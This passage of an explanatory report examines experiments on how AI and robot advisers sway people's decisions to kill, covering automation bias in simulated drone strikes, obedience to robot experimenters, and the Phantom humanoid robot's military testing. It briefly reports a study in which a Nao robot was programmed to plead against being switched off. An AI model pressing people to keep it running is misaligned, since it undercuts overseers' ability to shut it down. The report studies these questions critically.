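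More seriously, the shortening may have little to do with agency. Other researchers had found it when people merely watched someone else act, as Dewey and Knoblich (2014) noted in *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency Measure the Same Thing?* One explanation is that people perceive any cause and its effect as closer together in time. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* cites experiments in which the shortening was about as strong without an intended action as with one. The dispute continues, and *Implicit and explicit sense of agency in individuals with obsessive-compulsive tendencies*, from December 2025, describes both substantial evidence that intention is necessary for the shortening and newer work suggesting that its link with agency is only indirect.

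Which of these views is right affects what the cadets' estimates mean. If the shortening reflects perceived causation, a cadet could clearly perceive that the key caused the tone without feeling that they had killed someone. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding* cites research suggesting that attention may also matter, and people presumably pay more attention when lives are at stake.

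### Why the two measures disagree

In the 2025 results, implicit agency was higher in hard trials than in easy ones, while stated responsibility, the other measure of agency, was lower with an AI than without one. These findings don't contradict each other because they come from different comparisons. A person could feel more involved in a difficult decision and still think that an adviser shares the responsibility for it.

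The two measures conflict more directly in the pilot, where recommendations lowered stated responsibility by 25 points but had no significant effect on the judged delays. Salatino and colleagues suggest that people judge their responsibility partly from the social situation, such as whether someone else was advising them, while the judged delays depend on a separate process. They also suggest that the three displays may have been too similar to affect the delays. The pilot cannot distinguish between these explanations, and neither would be needed if the judged delays do not measure agency.

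The team had expected more agency in the hard trials, because an earlier experiment by Moretto and colleagues had found that a moral context increases it. When the pilot study found less, they proposed that cadets had distanced themselves from a choice that might kill allies. They also thought the grey squares might have been too abstract to engage the cadets' emotions, and that a display should show the consequences. The 2025 increase fits their original expectation. But the hard trials also differ from the easy ones in difficulty and probably in the attention they demand, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the moral stakes.

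Responsibility ratings fell with both the conservative and the aggressive AI, so cadets were not simply disowning attacks that a machine had recommended. The experiment had no human adviser, however, so the drop may have nothing to do with AI. Someone who takes advice from a colleague might also claim less responsibility, perhaps justifiably.

It is also unclear whether feeling less responsible makes people more willing to fire. The team expected it to, but advice could affect the decision and the responsibility rating separately. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, an imaging study, gives another reason for doubt. It found that officer cadets had a lower implicit sense of agency than civilians when they disobeyed orders, even when they did so to help someone. If the measure is valid, people can refuse an order while feeling little agency over the refusal, so a low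 score does not show a lack of restraint.

### Four seconds to decide

Software is supposed to help operators decide quickly, so the team next tested whether time pressure makes them rely on it. In Salatino, Prével and colleagues' *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (2025), 36 cadets and officers read scenarios with varying risks to civilians, allies and infrastructure. They had either 4 or 15 seconds to decide. In half the conditions, an AI recommendation appeared after they had reviewed the details. They then pressed a key, saw a picture of a good or bad outcome and rated their responsibility.

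The cadets attacked in 96 percent of the trials where an attack was clearly justified, 2 percent of those where it was clearly wrong, and 60 percent of the morally hard ones. Salatino and colleagues reported that neither the AI nor the time limit affected these rates. Responsibility averaged 69 with the AI and 75 without it. It averaged 71 under the shorter time limit and 73 under the longer one, and the drop was larger in the hard trials, from 74 to 70.

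So participants felt a little less responsible but did not attack more. This suggests that responsibility ratings are a poor substitute for measuring restraint. Here too, though, advice can push some decisions towards firing and others away from it without changing the average attack rate. Participants also rated themselves after seeing the outcome, so their answers may partly reflect relief or regret.

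*Split-Second Decisions*, a preprint on a very similar drone task, addresses the problem of averages by making some of the AI's suggestions obviously wrong. Cadets and officers were more likely to follow wrong and morally questionable recommendations when the AI gave them, which is the clearest sign of automation bias in these experiments. Time pressure did not increase the effect. Participants also seemed to adjust their sense of responsibility when the AI was wrong, so they were still judging its advice to some extent.

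Even the 15-second limit used as "low" time pressure in the conference paper is shorter than the 20 seconds that an Israeli officer said he spent on each of Lavender's targets. An experiment that compares 4 seconds with 15 cannot show what an operator would do with ten minutes and a map.

Experienced officers may also be more restrained than cadets. To choose the hard scenarios for *Split-Second Decisions*, the researchers asked five officers to sort 128 situations, and then asked five others whether they would attack in the 55 that the first group found morally demanding. They kept 15 in which at least one officer would have attacked. The officers chose to attack 20 percent of the time, compared with the 60 percent in the time-pressure paper. The two studies have matching designs and may share scenarios. However, five officers are too few to establish a difference, and they did not have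 to act as drone pilots.

### Larger samples and other armies

According to the editorial *Exploring human-autonomous interactions* (Lo Bue, Prével and Salatino, 2026), the team had published three studies of the drone task by May 2026. No independent group appears to have repeated the task. Other researchers have tested military advice with different tasks, and their results give less cause for alarm about automation bias.

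The largest study is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. They built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially when many civilians might die. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) writes that the team found no evidence of automation bias, and that more detailed information removed the difference in approval between the two sources.

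This is compatible with the Brussels result, because the Israeli study compared software with a human source, whereas the Brussels team compared it with no adviser. An officer can trust software less than a colleague and still be influenced by it. The Israeli finding is harder to reconcile with the accounts of officers approving Lavender's proposals with little scrutiny, but people who know that researchers are watching may take more care than they would during a war.

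It is unclear whether extra detail makes people more restrained. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reproduces the study's abstract, which credits explanations with "more thoughtful evaluations" of the software's recommendations. But if people were hesitating over strikes that would kill many civilians because they distrusted the software, an explanation that removes the distrust may also remove the hesitation, which would be an improvement only if the recommendation was sound.

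Training might help people judge this. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After each answer, most received a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The cadets switched about 40 percent less often than 702 young members of the public who had done the same task. They switched nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser had been thoroughly tested as when they were told it was still in testing, but whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference.

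Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education gave the cadets better-calibrated trust in AI. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. They had identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, against 52 percent for the public, which is about the rate expected from guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The cadets also took the test three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar. Nobody had to decide whether to fire, so the experiment tested identification rather than willingness to kill.

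An Australian team did ask people whether to shoot. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), participants saw simulated battlefield scenes with or without software that labelled what was on the screen. The labels had no significant effect, at least in fairly simple scenes where people trusted their own eyes. An operator looking at a blurred figure or a list of names has much less independent evidence for overruling the software.

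All these experiments measure the response to one proposal at a time. Shereshevsky thinks the greater danger may be the number of proposals. Armies have often left lawful targets alone because they could not find or attack them all. In his illustration, human analysts find 100 legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system finds 50 a day. At that rate, officers who rejected nine out of ten proposals would still approve more than 1,800 strikes a year.

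## Robot advisers with bodies and faces

In the Brussels experiments, the adviser was a message on a display. Advisers can also have a voice, a face or a body, and earlier studies had found that people trust robots more when the robots make eye contact, vary their tone or show emotion. If the same is true of decisions to kill, an army could change how often its operators follow a recommendation by changing how the adviser looks or sounds, without changing the software that produces the recommendation.

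### Eight photographs and a second opinion

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments in which people controlled a simulated armed drone with advice from a robot. Colin Holbrook is a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Merced. The US Air Force's research office paid for the work.

The drone visited 12 destinations. At each one, eight grey aerial photographs of buildings appeared one after another for 0.65 seconds each. Four were marked with a tick, meaning enemies, and four with a tilde (~), meaning civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which it had carried. Participants chose "enemy" or "ally", rated their confidence from 0 to 100 and heard the robot's opinion. They then chose again and rated their confidence again. After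 one more comment from the robot, they either fired a missile, which blew up the site on the screen, or withdrew.

The robot's advice was worthless because it disagreed with half of each participant's answers, whether or not they were right. Participants never learned how well they were doing. The robot warned them that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. Before the task, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. They also explained that surviving enemies would kill civilians, so a participant could not protect the innocent by never firing.

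The first experiment tested the effect of an adviser's physical presence on 135 students. For 66 of them, the adviser was a RoboThespian, a humanoid robot 1.75 metres tall with moving arms and an expressive face, placed about two metres from their table. The other 69 saw an animated version projected at the same height, with the same words and gestures.

When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 percent of cases, and in 61.9 percent their final decision about the missile went against their first identification. They rarely changed an answer that the robot had endorsed (1.2 percent). The robot's physical presence made no detectable difference to these results, although students rated the robot in the room as slightly more intelligent. The estimate of its effect is imprecise, and the data are consistent with a body making the robot's disagreement anywhere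 from a quarter to three times as influential, in terms of odds.

People who first thought they had seen civilians were less likely to reverse their decision than people who thought they had seen enemies. Advice to spare a target was therefore more effective than advice to fire, which Holbrook and colleagues attribute to a reluctance to kill even in a simulation. This result bears most directly on restraint, but their analysis did not control for participants' initial confidence, so participants may simply have been surer when they answered "ally".

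### How the advice affected accuracy

Participants' first answers were right 72.1 percent of the time. When the robot disagreed, their accuracy fell to 53.8 percent. This drop is large but smaller than the reversal rate alone would produce.

If participants started out as accurate on the trials in which the robot disagreed as on the others, they would have begun with about 72 right answers and 28 wrong ones in every 100 such trials. Reversing 58.3 percent of both would have left them with 46 right answers, 30 of them kept and 16 corrected. To reach 53.8, they must have reversed wrong answers more often than right ones. The figures fit if they gave up about 53 percent of their right answers and 72 percent of their wrong ones, keeping 34 and correcting 20.

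Participants probably relied on their confidence when deciding whether to switch answers. Those who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had rated their confidence in it at 66 on average, compared with 49 for those who switched. So participants had some sense of when they were guessing, but they did not rely on it enough. They would have got 72 answers out of 100 right by ignoring the robot, compared with 28 by obeying it every time it disagreed.

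"Overtrust" may be a harsh word, because participants had no way to check the advice, and an unsure person has good reason to listen to a second opinion. The only clue to the robot's accuracy was how often it disagreed with them. If a person is right 72 percent of the time and a robot 90 percent, and their mistakes are unrelated, they should disagree on about four of the 12 destinations, but this robot disagreed on six. Few people would notice the difference while trying to remember photographs. Operators in a war can also be unable to check advice, since they may never find out whom a strike killed.

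Participants who switched to the robot's answer seem to have still doubted it, since their average confidence was 49 before they heard the robot and 48 afterwards. In a real attack, such doubt would be a reason to wait or look again, but in the experiment they could only fire or withdraw.

### A face, a voice and a text box

In the second experiment, Holbrook and colleagues tested the effect of humanlike design on 423 American adults, who did the same task online. Every robot was now an image on the participant's screen.

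| Robot | How it gave its advice | Rated humanlikeness (1–5) | Rated intelligence (1–5) | Identifications reversed after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking humanoid | Speech, gestures and facial expressions that responded to each choice | 2.61 | 4.00 | 67.9% |
| Talking box with cameras | The same speech | 2.54 | 4.17 | 68.9% |
| The same box, mostly silent | A spoken introduction, then a text box | 2.30 | 3.97 | 65.1% |

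People reversed their answers about as often for the talking box as for the humanoid, so the face and body made little or no difference beyond that of speech. Speech made a difference of three or four percentage points. Even with the silent box, people reversed their answers in almost two-thirds of cases.

The comparison may understate the effect of form, because participants rated even the humanoid below the middle of the scale for humanlikeness and barely above the box that spoke. A robot that people could mistake for a person might have more influence. Unlike the speaking box, the silent box neither spoke its advice nor reacted to what the participant chose, so the experiment cannot show whether the voice or the reactions mattered.

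Holbrook and colleagues report that the talking robots were significantly more influential than the silent one, but their table of estimates appears to contradict this. The extra effect of disagreement is −0.90 for the humanoid and −1.31 for the talking box. According to the table's notes, disagreement and a reversed answer are both coded as 1, so the negative numbers would mean that the talking robots influenced people less than the silent one did.

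The notes are probably wrong. For someone who had correctly identified an ally and was working with the silent box, they imply a 14 percent chance of a reversal after the robot agreed and a 99 percent chance after it disagreed. The paper reports rates of about 2 percent and 65 percent. The estimates make sense if the model predicted whether people kept their answer and used the categories labelled 1 as its baseline, as some statistical programs do by default. They then imply that nearly everyone kept their answer when the robot agreed and about a third kept it when the robot disagreed, which matches the results. The negative signs then mean that the talking robots had more influence, which is consistent with the text.

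This reading also makes the finding look weaker, because it allows a separate comparison of the trials in which the robot disagreed. In those trials, neither talking robot changed identifications significantly more often than the silent box did (*p* = 0.33 and 0.24). The overall result is significant partly because of the rare occasions when people abandoned an answer that the robot had supported. After disagreeing, both talking robots did have slightly more influence on the decision to fire or withdraw, with *p*-values just under the usual 0.05 threshold. The effect of conversation is therefore small and uncertain.

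### Three months with the same adviser

People in Holbrook's experiments had only just met their robot. A military team might work with one for months, and familiarity could make the team either more trusting or more alert to the robot's faults. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied 62 American military cadets, with an average age of 19, who spent three months of a strategy course with an assistant. Forty-one cadets had a Furhat, a robot head with a projected face, and 21 had a person. Both kinds of assistant gathered intelligence, checked targets and analysed threats in a simulated command centre.

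At the end, each cadet faced a dilemma about a hypothetical war and chose one of five outcomes.

| Option | Who dies | Approximate deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All the soldiers, no civilians | 6 million |
| 2 | Most of the soldiers, few civilians | 6 million |
| 3 | A balance of both | 5 million |
| 4 | Few soldiers, most of the civilians | 5 million |
| 5 | No soldiers, all the civilians | 4 million |

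The cadets first chose without advice. Their assistant then recommended minimising total deaths, which favours option 5, and they chose again. Finally, the same assistant recommended minimising civilian deaths, which favours option 1, and they chose a third time.

After the first recommendation, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser changed their answer (48.8 percent), as did 10 of the 21 with a human adviser (47.6 percent). The median answer moved from option 2 to option 3, so advice to save more lives overall led cadets to accept more civilian deaths. After the opposite advice, 28 of those 30 cadets changed their answer again, including all ten with a human adviser. Six cadets who had kept their original answer after the first recommendation also changed. All 34 moved towards protecting civilians.

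Just over half of the 30 ended where they had started. Tossell and colleagues describe a "moral rebound", in which people reassert their own values after a machine has influenced them. Their experiment could not distinguish this from simply following the latest advice. Most cadets had leaned towards protecting civilians from the start, so returning to their own view and obeying the second recommendation would have led to much the same answers. About a third finished more protective of civilians than they had been at first, which suggests that the second recommendation did more than undo the first one's influence. Reversing the order of the recommendations for half of the cadets would have helped to distinguish the explanations.

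The nearly identical rates for robots and humans also do not establish that the two kinds of adviser have equal influence. With groups this small, the true difference could plausibly be about 25 percentage points in either direction. Tossell and colleagues planned an equivalence test to check whether the difference was small enough to ignore, with the limit set at 0.75 points on the five-point scale, but they report no result for it.

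The robot's face may not have mattered much, because both groups received the recommendations as written text. The groups differed in whom the cadets associated with the text after three months. No group answered three times without advice, so some of the changes may have come from being asked again. The cadets were young, had studied military ethics and were deciding the fate of millions on paper, which is very different from approving one strike.

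The cadets' explanations suggest that they questioned whether the robot could understand morality at all, but treated the human as a moral agent who might be wrong. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer," while another wrote of the human adviser, "He's an idiot." Yet the robot's advice swayed about as many cadets as the human's did. People who can explain why they distrust an adviser may still be influenced by it, at least when the advice comes with a simple argument such as a lower death toll.

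### Orders from a robot

A robot could give orders as well as advice. Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023), in *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, replaced the professor in Milgram's obedience experiment with a humanoid robot. They used the shortened procedure that stops at the tenth switch, with the learner in the next room. Of the 20 people who took orders from the robot, 18 pressed all ten switches, and so did 18 of the 20 who took orders from a professor. Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to* reports that the two who defied the robot both stopped at the eighth switch, while those who defied the professor stopped at the seventh and ninth.

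This shows that a human face is not necessary for someone to obey an order to hurt another person, but not that robots have as much authority as professors. With only twenty people per group, a difference of 15 percentage points could easily go undetected, and when nine in ten people obey whoever gives the order, there is little room for a difference to appear. The participants also knew that a university had set up the experiment, so they may have been obeying the psychologists who put the robot in charge.

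Other researchers have used merely tedious or embarrassing tasks, which more people refuse. At the University of Manitoba, experimenters asked people to rename computer files by hand for up to 80 minutes. According to the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014), the supervisor was either a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat or a Nao, a 58-centimetre robot with a childlike voice. When participants tried to quit, both gave increasingly firm prompts modelled on Milgram's.

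Haring, Satterfield and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, used a more military task. People practised finding hostile vehicles in blurry radar images while a coach gave them feedback. Each time they asked to move on to the test, the coach urged them to keep practising, and the session ended at the fifth request. The researchers measured how long people continued after their first request. Schneeberger, Ehrhardt and colleagues (2019), in *Would you Follow my Instructions if I was not Human?*, gave 60 women increasingly awkward instructions, such as to gallop like a horse or secretly pocket a pen. Either a woman or an animated character gave the instructions over a video link, and the two were equally effective. They also summarise a similar experiment by Menne, who used a Nao robot. In the most recent of these studies, researchers at SWPS University had people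 work under the supervision of a person or a humanoid robot.

| Experiment | Measure | Human in charge | Robot in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grzyb and colleagues | Pressed all ten switches | 90% | 90% |
| Menne | Carried out every embarrassing task | 77% | 76% |
| SWPS University | Obeyed while working | 75% | 63% |
| First Manitoba experiment | Renamed files to the end | 86% | 46% |
| Haring and colleagues, civilians | Minutes of extra practice | 21.5 | 9.6 (Nao), 9.8 (Roomba) |
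| Haring and colleagues, cadets | Minutes of extra practice | 27.6 | 8.8 (Nao), 11.4 (Roomba), 7.8 (Baxter) |

People obeyed humans more than robots mainly when the work was long and dull. Schneeberger and colleagues mention that participants in the tedious experiments likely felt committed to the human experimenter but not to the robot. Milgram's participants seem to have found it awkward to defy someone face to face, and a Nao robot may be easier to disappoint. Rank could also have played a part in Haring's study, where most participants were first-year students at the US Air Force Academy and the human coach was a fourth-year cadet.

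The shape of the robot made little difference. Haring's machines ranged from a modified Roomba, a disc-shaped vacuum cleaner with a camera on top, to the Nao, which has a head, arms and legs. Haring included Baxter, a humanoid about six feet tall, to test whether people had ignored the Nao because it was small and cute. No robot produced significantly more practice than any other, and cadets' average practice time was longest with the Roomba. Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016), in *Please continue, we need more data*, likewise found that a robot's form had no effect on obedience in the file-renaming task. They suspected that the authority people attributed to the robot mattered more.

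Giving a robot authority can make it less persuasive. In a study described in Scientific American's *To Better Persuade a Human, a Robot Should Use This Trick*, Shane Saunderson introduced a Pepper robot as the participant's peer in some tasks and put it in charge in others. People were more willing to change their answers when the robot was a peer. A targeting assistant that behaves like a helpful colleague might therefore be harder to resist than one that sounds like a commander.

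### In the room or on a screen

A robot adviser could be in the room with operators or appear on one of their displays. The evidence is mixed on whether physical presence matters. In an experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues, people were more likely to follow a strange suggestion, such as throwing books in the rubbish, when the robot was in the room than when they saw it by video. But the students in Holbrook's study responded to a projected robot much as they did to a physical one.

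Haring and colleagues found weak evidence that people practise longer when a coach is physically present. Civilian participants kept practising for an average of 15.6 minutes with a coach in the room and 11.7 minutes with one on live video. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but narrowly reached it once the researchers allowed for how long people had practised before asking to stop. Presence had no significant effect on how many images people examined. These averages include the human coaches, so they are limited evidence about robots alone, and each combination of coach and location had only ten participants.

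The type of request may explain part of the pattern. Someone who hesitates to throw away a book may want to avoid embarrassment in front of the robot, and that pressure could be stronger in person. But a person who can't remember whether a photograph carried a tick or a tilde wants information, which a projection can supply just as well. If so, moving a targeting adviser from a screen into the room would matter little while it only classified images, but more if it urged a reluctant operator to continue.

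### Form, conversation and competence

In Holbrook's second experiment, adding a humanlike face and body to a machine that already talked had no detectable effect, and adding conversation to a silent machine raised reversals by at most four percentage points. The other 65 points came from being contradicted by a machine that people believed could do the task, whether or not it talked or looked human.

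Perceived competence is the most likely explanation for that belief. In both experiments, participants who rated the robot as more intelligent were more likely to follow it. In the second, participants rated the robot's ability at the task 3.8 out of 5 and their own 2.9. But they gave these ratings after they had finished, and someone who has repeatedly deferred to a robot has a motive to call it intelligent. The West Point study provides better evidence. Cadets in that study took advice more often when they thought the adviser had passed thorough testing. In UC Merced's *Study* (2024), Holbrook warns that people who see AI do something extraordinary in one area tend to assume it will be as good in another.

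Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, however, note in *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* that in their earlier simulated emergencies people followed robots away from marked exits and towards danger, especially when the robot had a humanlike body. Frightened people may be more inclined to treat a machine as a companion, or they may expect a robot with legs to know the way out of a building but not to be better than a box-shaped one at interpreting a photograph. The team has since designed a virtual-reality test in which a gunman attacks a university building, comparing a humanoid, a plainer robot and a robot that switches itself off. The last condition would show what people do without advice. Neither Holbrook's drone task nor Tossell's dilemma included such a group.

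Both studies measured deference to the adviser rather than willingness to kill, and deference can weaken restraint or strengthen it. Holbrook's robot recommended firing at some targets and sparing others, so a participant who always deferred could have fired no more missiles than one who never did. Tossell's cadets moved towards choices that would kill civilians and then away from them within a few minutes, depending on the advice. To test restraint, researchers could use an adviser that disagrees with participants only by calling civilians enemies, vary its face and voice, and count the missiles fired.

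To reduce deference to bad advice, Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they hear a recommendation, or showing it only when they ask, because similar measures reduced overreliance on AI in a meal-planning task. Their own results cast doubt on the first measure, since every participant committed to an answer before the robot gave its opinion, and most still deferred to it. Telling operators how often the adviser has been wrong on similar targets would address perceived competence more directly. The robot gave participants only a general warning that it was fallible, and they had no way to work out its error rate.

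## Humanoid weapons, attachment to robots and blame

The robots in Holbrook's experiments only advised people who could fire a missile. Foundation Future Industries, which Sankaet Pathak started in San Francisco in 2024, hopes to have its humanoid robot, Phantom, use weapons itself. Phantom has spent very little time near a battlefield, so most of the evidence about how a human-shaped weapon might affect people comes from bomb-disposal teams and experiments with imaginary machines.

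### Phantom in Ukraine

The first model, the Phantom MK-1, is about 175 centimetres tall and weighs roughly 80 kilograms. The Independent (Uganda)'s *Rise of the AI soldiers* (2026) describes its jet-black steel shell and tinted visor, and reports that it held a revolver, a pistol, a shotgun and a replica of an M-16 rifle at a demonstration in late February 2026.

The company also sent two MK-1s to Ukraine that month, and accounts of their work there differ. *Two humanoid soldier robots delivered to Ukraine by US company* (Levytska, 2026) cites a report in Time that they were initially sent to support reconnaissance at the front. The Next Web's *A startup with Eric Trump as adviser is testing humanoid robots* says the tests focused on logistics in hazardous areas. Ukrinform's *US start-up plans to send new humanoid military robots to Ukraine* calls the exercise a "pilot demonstration". RBC-Ukraine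 makes the strongest claim, that the robots mainly delivered ammunition and supplies to positions under fire.

Much of this information seems to come from the company. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence declined to comment and the Pentagon did not respond to journalists, according to The Public's *Ukraine is already testing humanoid robots on the front line*. Pathak told CNBC that the tests proved the robots could collect supplies where soldiers now risk their lives. He may be right, but no independent count of the trips appears to be public. None of these accounts describes a Phantom firing a weapon in Ukraine.

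The robots' failures are less disputed. The MK-1 could carry only about 20 kilograms, was not waterproof and had too little battery life for wide use, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Testing Shows Limited Suitability of Phantom MK-1 Humanoid Robots*. InternetUA's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026) reports that the tests also showed that a robot in the field needs stronger joints and must be able to get up by itself after a fall.

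In November 2026 the company presented the Phantom MK2, which is protected against rain and dust and has stronger motors that let it carry 91 kilograms. Pathak says a simpler design has halved the cost of materials and parts. The company also says the new control system can learn a task from as few as 60 human demonstrations. The BBC's *Could humanoid robots be heading for the battlefield?* reports that in June Pathak had promised more, including about six hours of running time, recovery from falls and wrists that would help the robot fire weapons. InternetUA reports that the MK2 only partly solves the earlier problems, and does not confirm those three promises.

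The company's production plans are another reason for caution. It aimed to build 10,000 robots in 2026 (The Next Web, *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president’s son*) but had produced about ten by September (Tangermann, 2026, *These Robot Soldiers Are Getting Downright Terrifying*). In late October it ran short of cash and paid its staff late. Early production of the MK2 is due to start in early 2027. Amir (2026), in *Ukraine wants combat humanoid robots*, expects simpler wheeled machines to keep their advantage in cost and technology.

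### Who would decide to fire

Foundation has repeatedly said that a person will make the decision to kill. In November 2025 it said that people would operate the robots and decide whether to fire, according to Electronics360's *Humanoid robot soldier brings Star Wars-style sci-fi to the battlefield* (2025). A year later it still supported military use only if a human kept the final decision on force. It was concentrating on logistics but had not ruled out armed versions if the US military asked for them.

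Pathak's own forecasts go further. He told Euronews that he expected to start testing ways to arm the robots "as early as next year", meaning 2027, as Politis' *Humanoid Combat Robots Could Deploy as Soon as 2027* reports. Duncan (2026), in *Killer robots are on the horizon*, writes that Pathak envisions reducing human involvement where speed is essential, such as when a robot has less than a minute to act but could save lives. CNBC's reporting likewise suggested that the robots would need to make "fully autonomous decisions" in some urgent situations, according to the Washington Examiner's *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?*

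Foundation could keep both positions by requiring a human decision now and dropping the requirement later. An operator would then lose the chance to refuse in the situations where a mistake is most likely. Foundation has not said publicly how much time an operator would have to decide, or what the robot would do if nobody answered.

Pathak defends humanoids on grounds of precision. He says an army could send robots into a building to go directly to the target instead of bombing the building. This resembles the argument that remote weapons make restraint easier, because the operator of a robot in a doorway can look again without risking anyone's life. But in 2025 he argued that enemies would not expose themselves to a docile robot, so "you have to be first body and deadly". If commanders accept that reasoning, they will not want operators to hesitate.

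### The operator

No published experiment appears to have had people control an armed humanoid, so claims about how such a weapon affects its operator are inferred from research on other machines.

In *Humanoid robots going to war?*, an article on an EY website, a reporter describes using a virtual-reality headset to make the robot Phantom punch and walk. If operators also aimed by moving their own arms, shooting would feel less like pressing a key and more like holding a gun. Greene's trolley experiments suggest that people object more to harm they inflict with their own muscles, and Cushman's volunteers reacted physically to firing a fake gun. Controls like these could therefore restore some of the aversion that a joystick removes. They wouldn't require a humanlike robot, since they could also move a pair of arms on a tracked vehicle.

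A camera at head height in a corridor would also show the operator a frightened person from a few metres away, much closer than the view from a Reaper drone. Petras and colleagues found signs of greater arousal when volunteers shot at close figures, but no change in how they shot. Close video also did not protect civilians around Kherson.

The robot's price could weaken an operator's restraint. An MK-1 costs about $150,000, according to The Next Web. An operator who risks only a machine can wait before firing, but only if losing the machine doesn't much matter. Someone responsible for one of a unit's few humanoids might fire at a person who may not be a threat to save the robot. Soldiers' attachment to the robot could have the same effect.

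### The comrade beside the machine

The best evidence on attachment comes from Julie Carpenter, who interviewed 23 American bomb-disposal personnel for her 2013 doctorate at the University of Washington. Their robots were tracked or wheeled machines with a mechanical arm and looked nothing like people. Many soldiers still named them, often after a celebrity, a wife or a girlfriend, and some painted the name on the side. They described feeling angry about losing an important tool when an explosion destroyed a robot, but some also felt sad. A soldier might talk about a robot as equipment and then add "poor little guy", or mention that the team had held a funeral.

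The soldiers told Carpenter that attachment did not affect their decisions about sending a robot into danger. That is plausible, since the robot's purpose was to stand next to the bomb in their place. But Carpenter relied on their own accounts and did not observe them at work, and a professional would not readily admit to delaying a mission to protect a robot. She also warned that more humanlike or animal-like robots could make such decisions harder.

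The funerals are also ambiguous, because a team may hold one without believing that the robot had feelings. Its members may mean it as a joke, want to relieve tension, or see in the destroyed robot a reminder of what nearly happened to them.

Mamak and Kowalczewska (2023), in *Military robots should not look like a humans*, argue that soldiers' attachment to robots could get people killed. A soldier might hesitate to sacrifice a robot to save a human being, or risk a life to recover one. Their argument is ethical and legal, and they ran no experiment, but they cite a 2019 study by Sari Nijssen and colleagues. Participants imagined a group of people in danger of death or serious injury, whom they could save by sacrificing a human, a humanlike robot or a machinelike robot. Some hesitated to sacrifice the robot. They hesitated more when the story described the robot as having feelings, so a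 humanlike shape may matter less than whether people believe the robot can feel.

Other researchers have tested how people treat a robot that is in the room with them. In 2018, Aike Horstmann and colleagues told volunteers to switch off a Nao, a small humanoid robot. It was programmed to plead with some of them to leave it on, and 13 of the 43 people who heard the plea did so. But when Christoph Bartneck and colleagues repeated Milgram's experiment in 2005 with a small robot as the learner, every participant went to the maximum voltage.

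Pressure probably explains much of the contrast. Horstmann's volunteers could leave the Nao on without any harm to anyone, whereas an experimenter told Bartneck's volunteers to continue. A soldier under fire has even stronger reasons to sacrifice the machine. Horstmann's experiment used the same robot body throughout, so it does not show whether the Nao's head and arms made a difference.

Such attachment may fade. Bhatti and Robert (2023), in *What Does It Mean to Anthropomorphize Robots?*, distinguish a robot's fixed humanlike design from people's changing response to it. They cite research in which people found it tiring to keep treating a robot as human and gradually came to treat it as a machine. The soldiers Carpenter studied seem instead to have grown fond of plain machines they relied on every day. Soldiers might feel less loyalty to a humanoid that keeps falling over than to a tracked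 robot that works.

### The person facing it

Mamak and Kowalczewska also argue that soldiers might mistake people for robots. If armies use humanoids, any upright figure could be a machine. A close encounter with an armed robot could be deadly, so a soldier has reason to shoot early and from far away, when people and robots are hardest to tell apart. At that distance, two legs and roughly human height may be enough to cause confusion.

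This would affect the restraint of opposing soldiers, including drone pilots. Mamak and Kowalczewska suggest that soldiers may be more willing to destroy equipment than to kill a person, even where both are lawful. A pilot reluctant to kill could tell himself that the figure on the screen is probably a robot. Students in the woodlouse experiment hesitated less at first when they knew nothing was dying, and even a slight chance that the target is not alive might have a similar effect.

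The same uncertainty could provide an excuse afterwards. Mamak and Kowalczewska compare it to a hunter who shoots at something in a bush that has the size and sound of a boar, and kills a man. The hunter made an honest mistake about the facts, but someone who deliberately shot a civilian might falsely claim to have made a similar one. Mamak and Kowalczewska do not expect this to happen often, and a soldier can already claim to have mistaken a civilian for a fighter. With about ten Phantoms in existence, the claim that a distant figure looked like one would not be very convincing, though it would become more so if armies bought thousands.

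The human form might also mislead people about what the robot can do. In Hiru News' *Could humanoid robots be heading for the battlefield*, Robert Griffin, who works on humanoids at a Florida research institute, says that it suggests human-level capability, although these machines cannot yet cope with open-ended uncertainty. A soldier who sees a head and two arms may assume that the robot will recognize raised hands as surrender. In Humanoid Guide's *Foundation Robotics tests Phantom for military humanoid roles*, Nicole van Rooijen, director of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, worries that civilians used to humanoids in ordinary life could misjudge the danger. Both concerns are reasonable, but nobody has tested them on people facing a weapon, and the Ukrainian ground robot to which three Russians surrendered in January 2026 was not humanlike.

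Mamak and Kowalczewska recommend that armies avoid the human shape. They point out that governments discussing autonomous weapons at the UN agreed on a principle against anthropomorphising them, but have paid more attention to words such as "decide" than to the machines' appearance. Avoiding the human shape would remove most of the confusion between people and robots. It would do less to prevent attachment, since the tracked machines with painted names suggest that people also become attached to robots that don't look human.

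### Blame for a robot's choice

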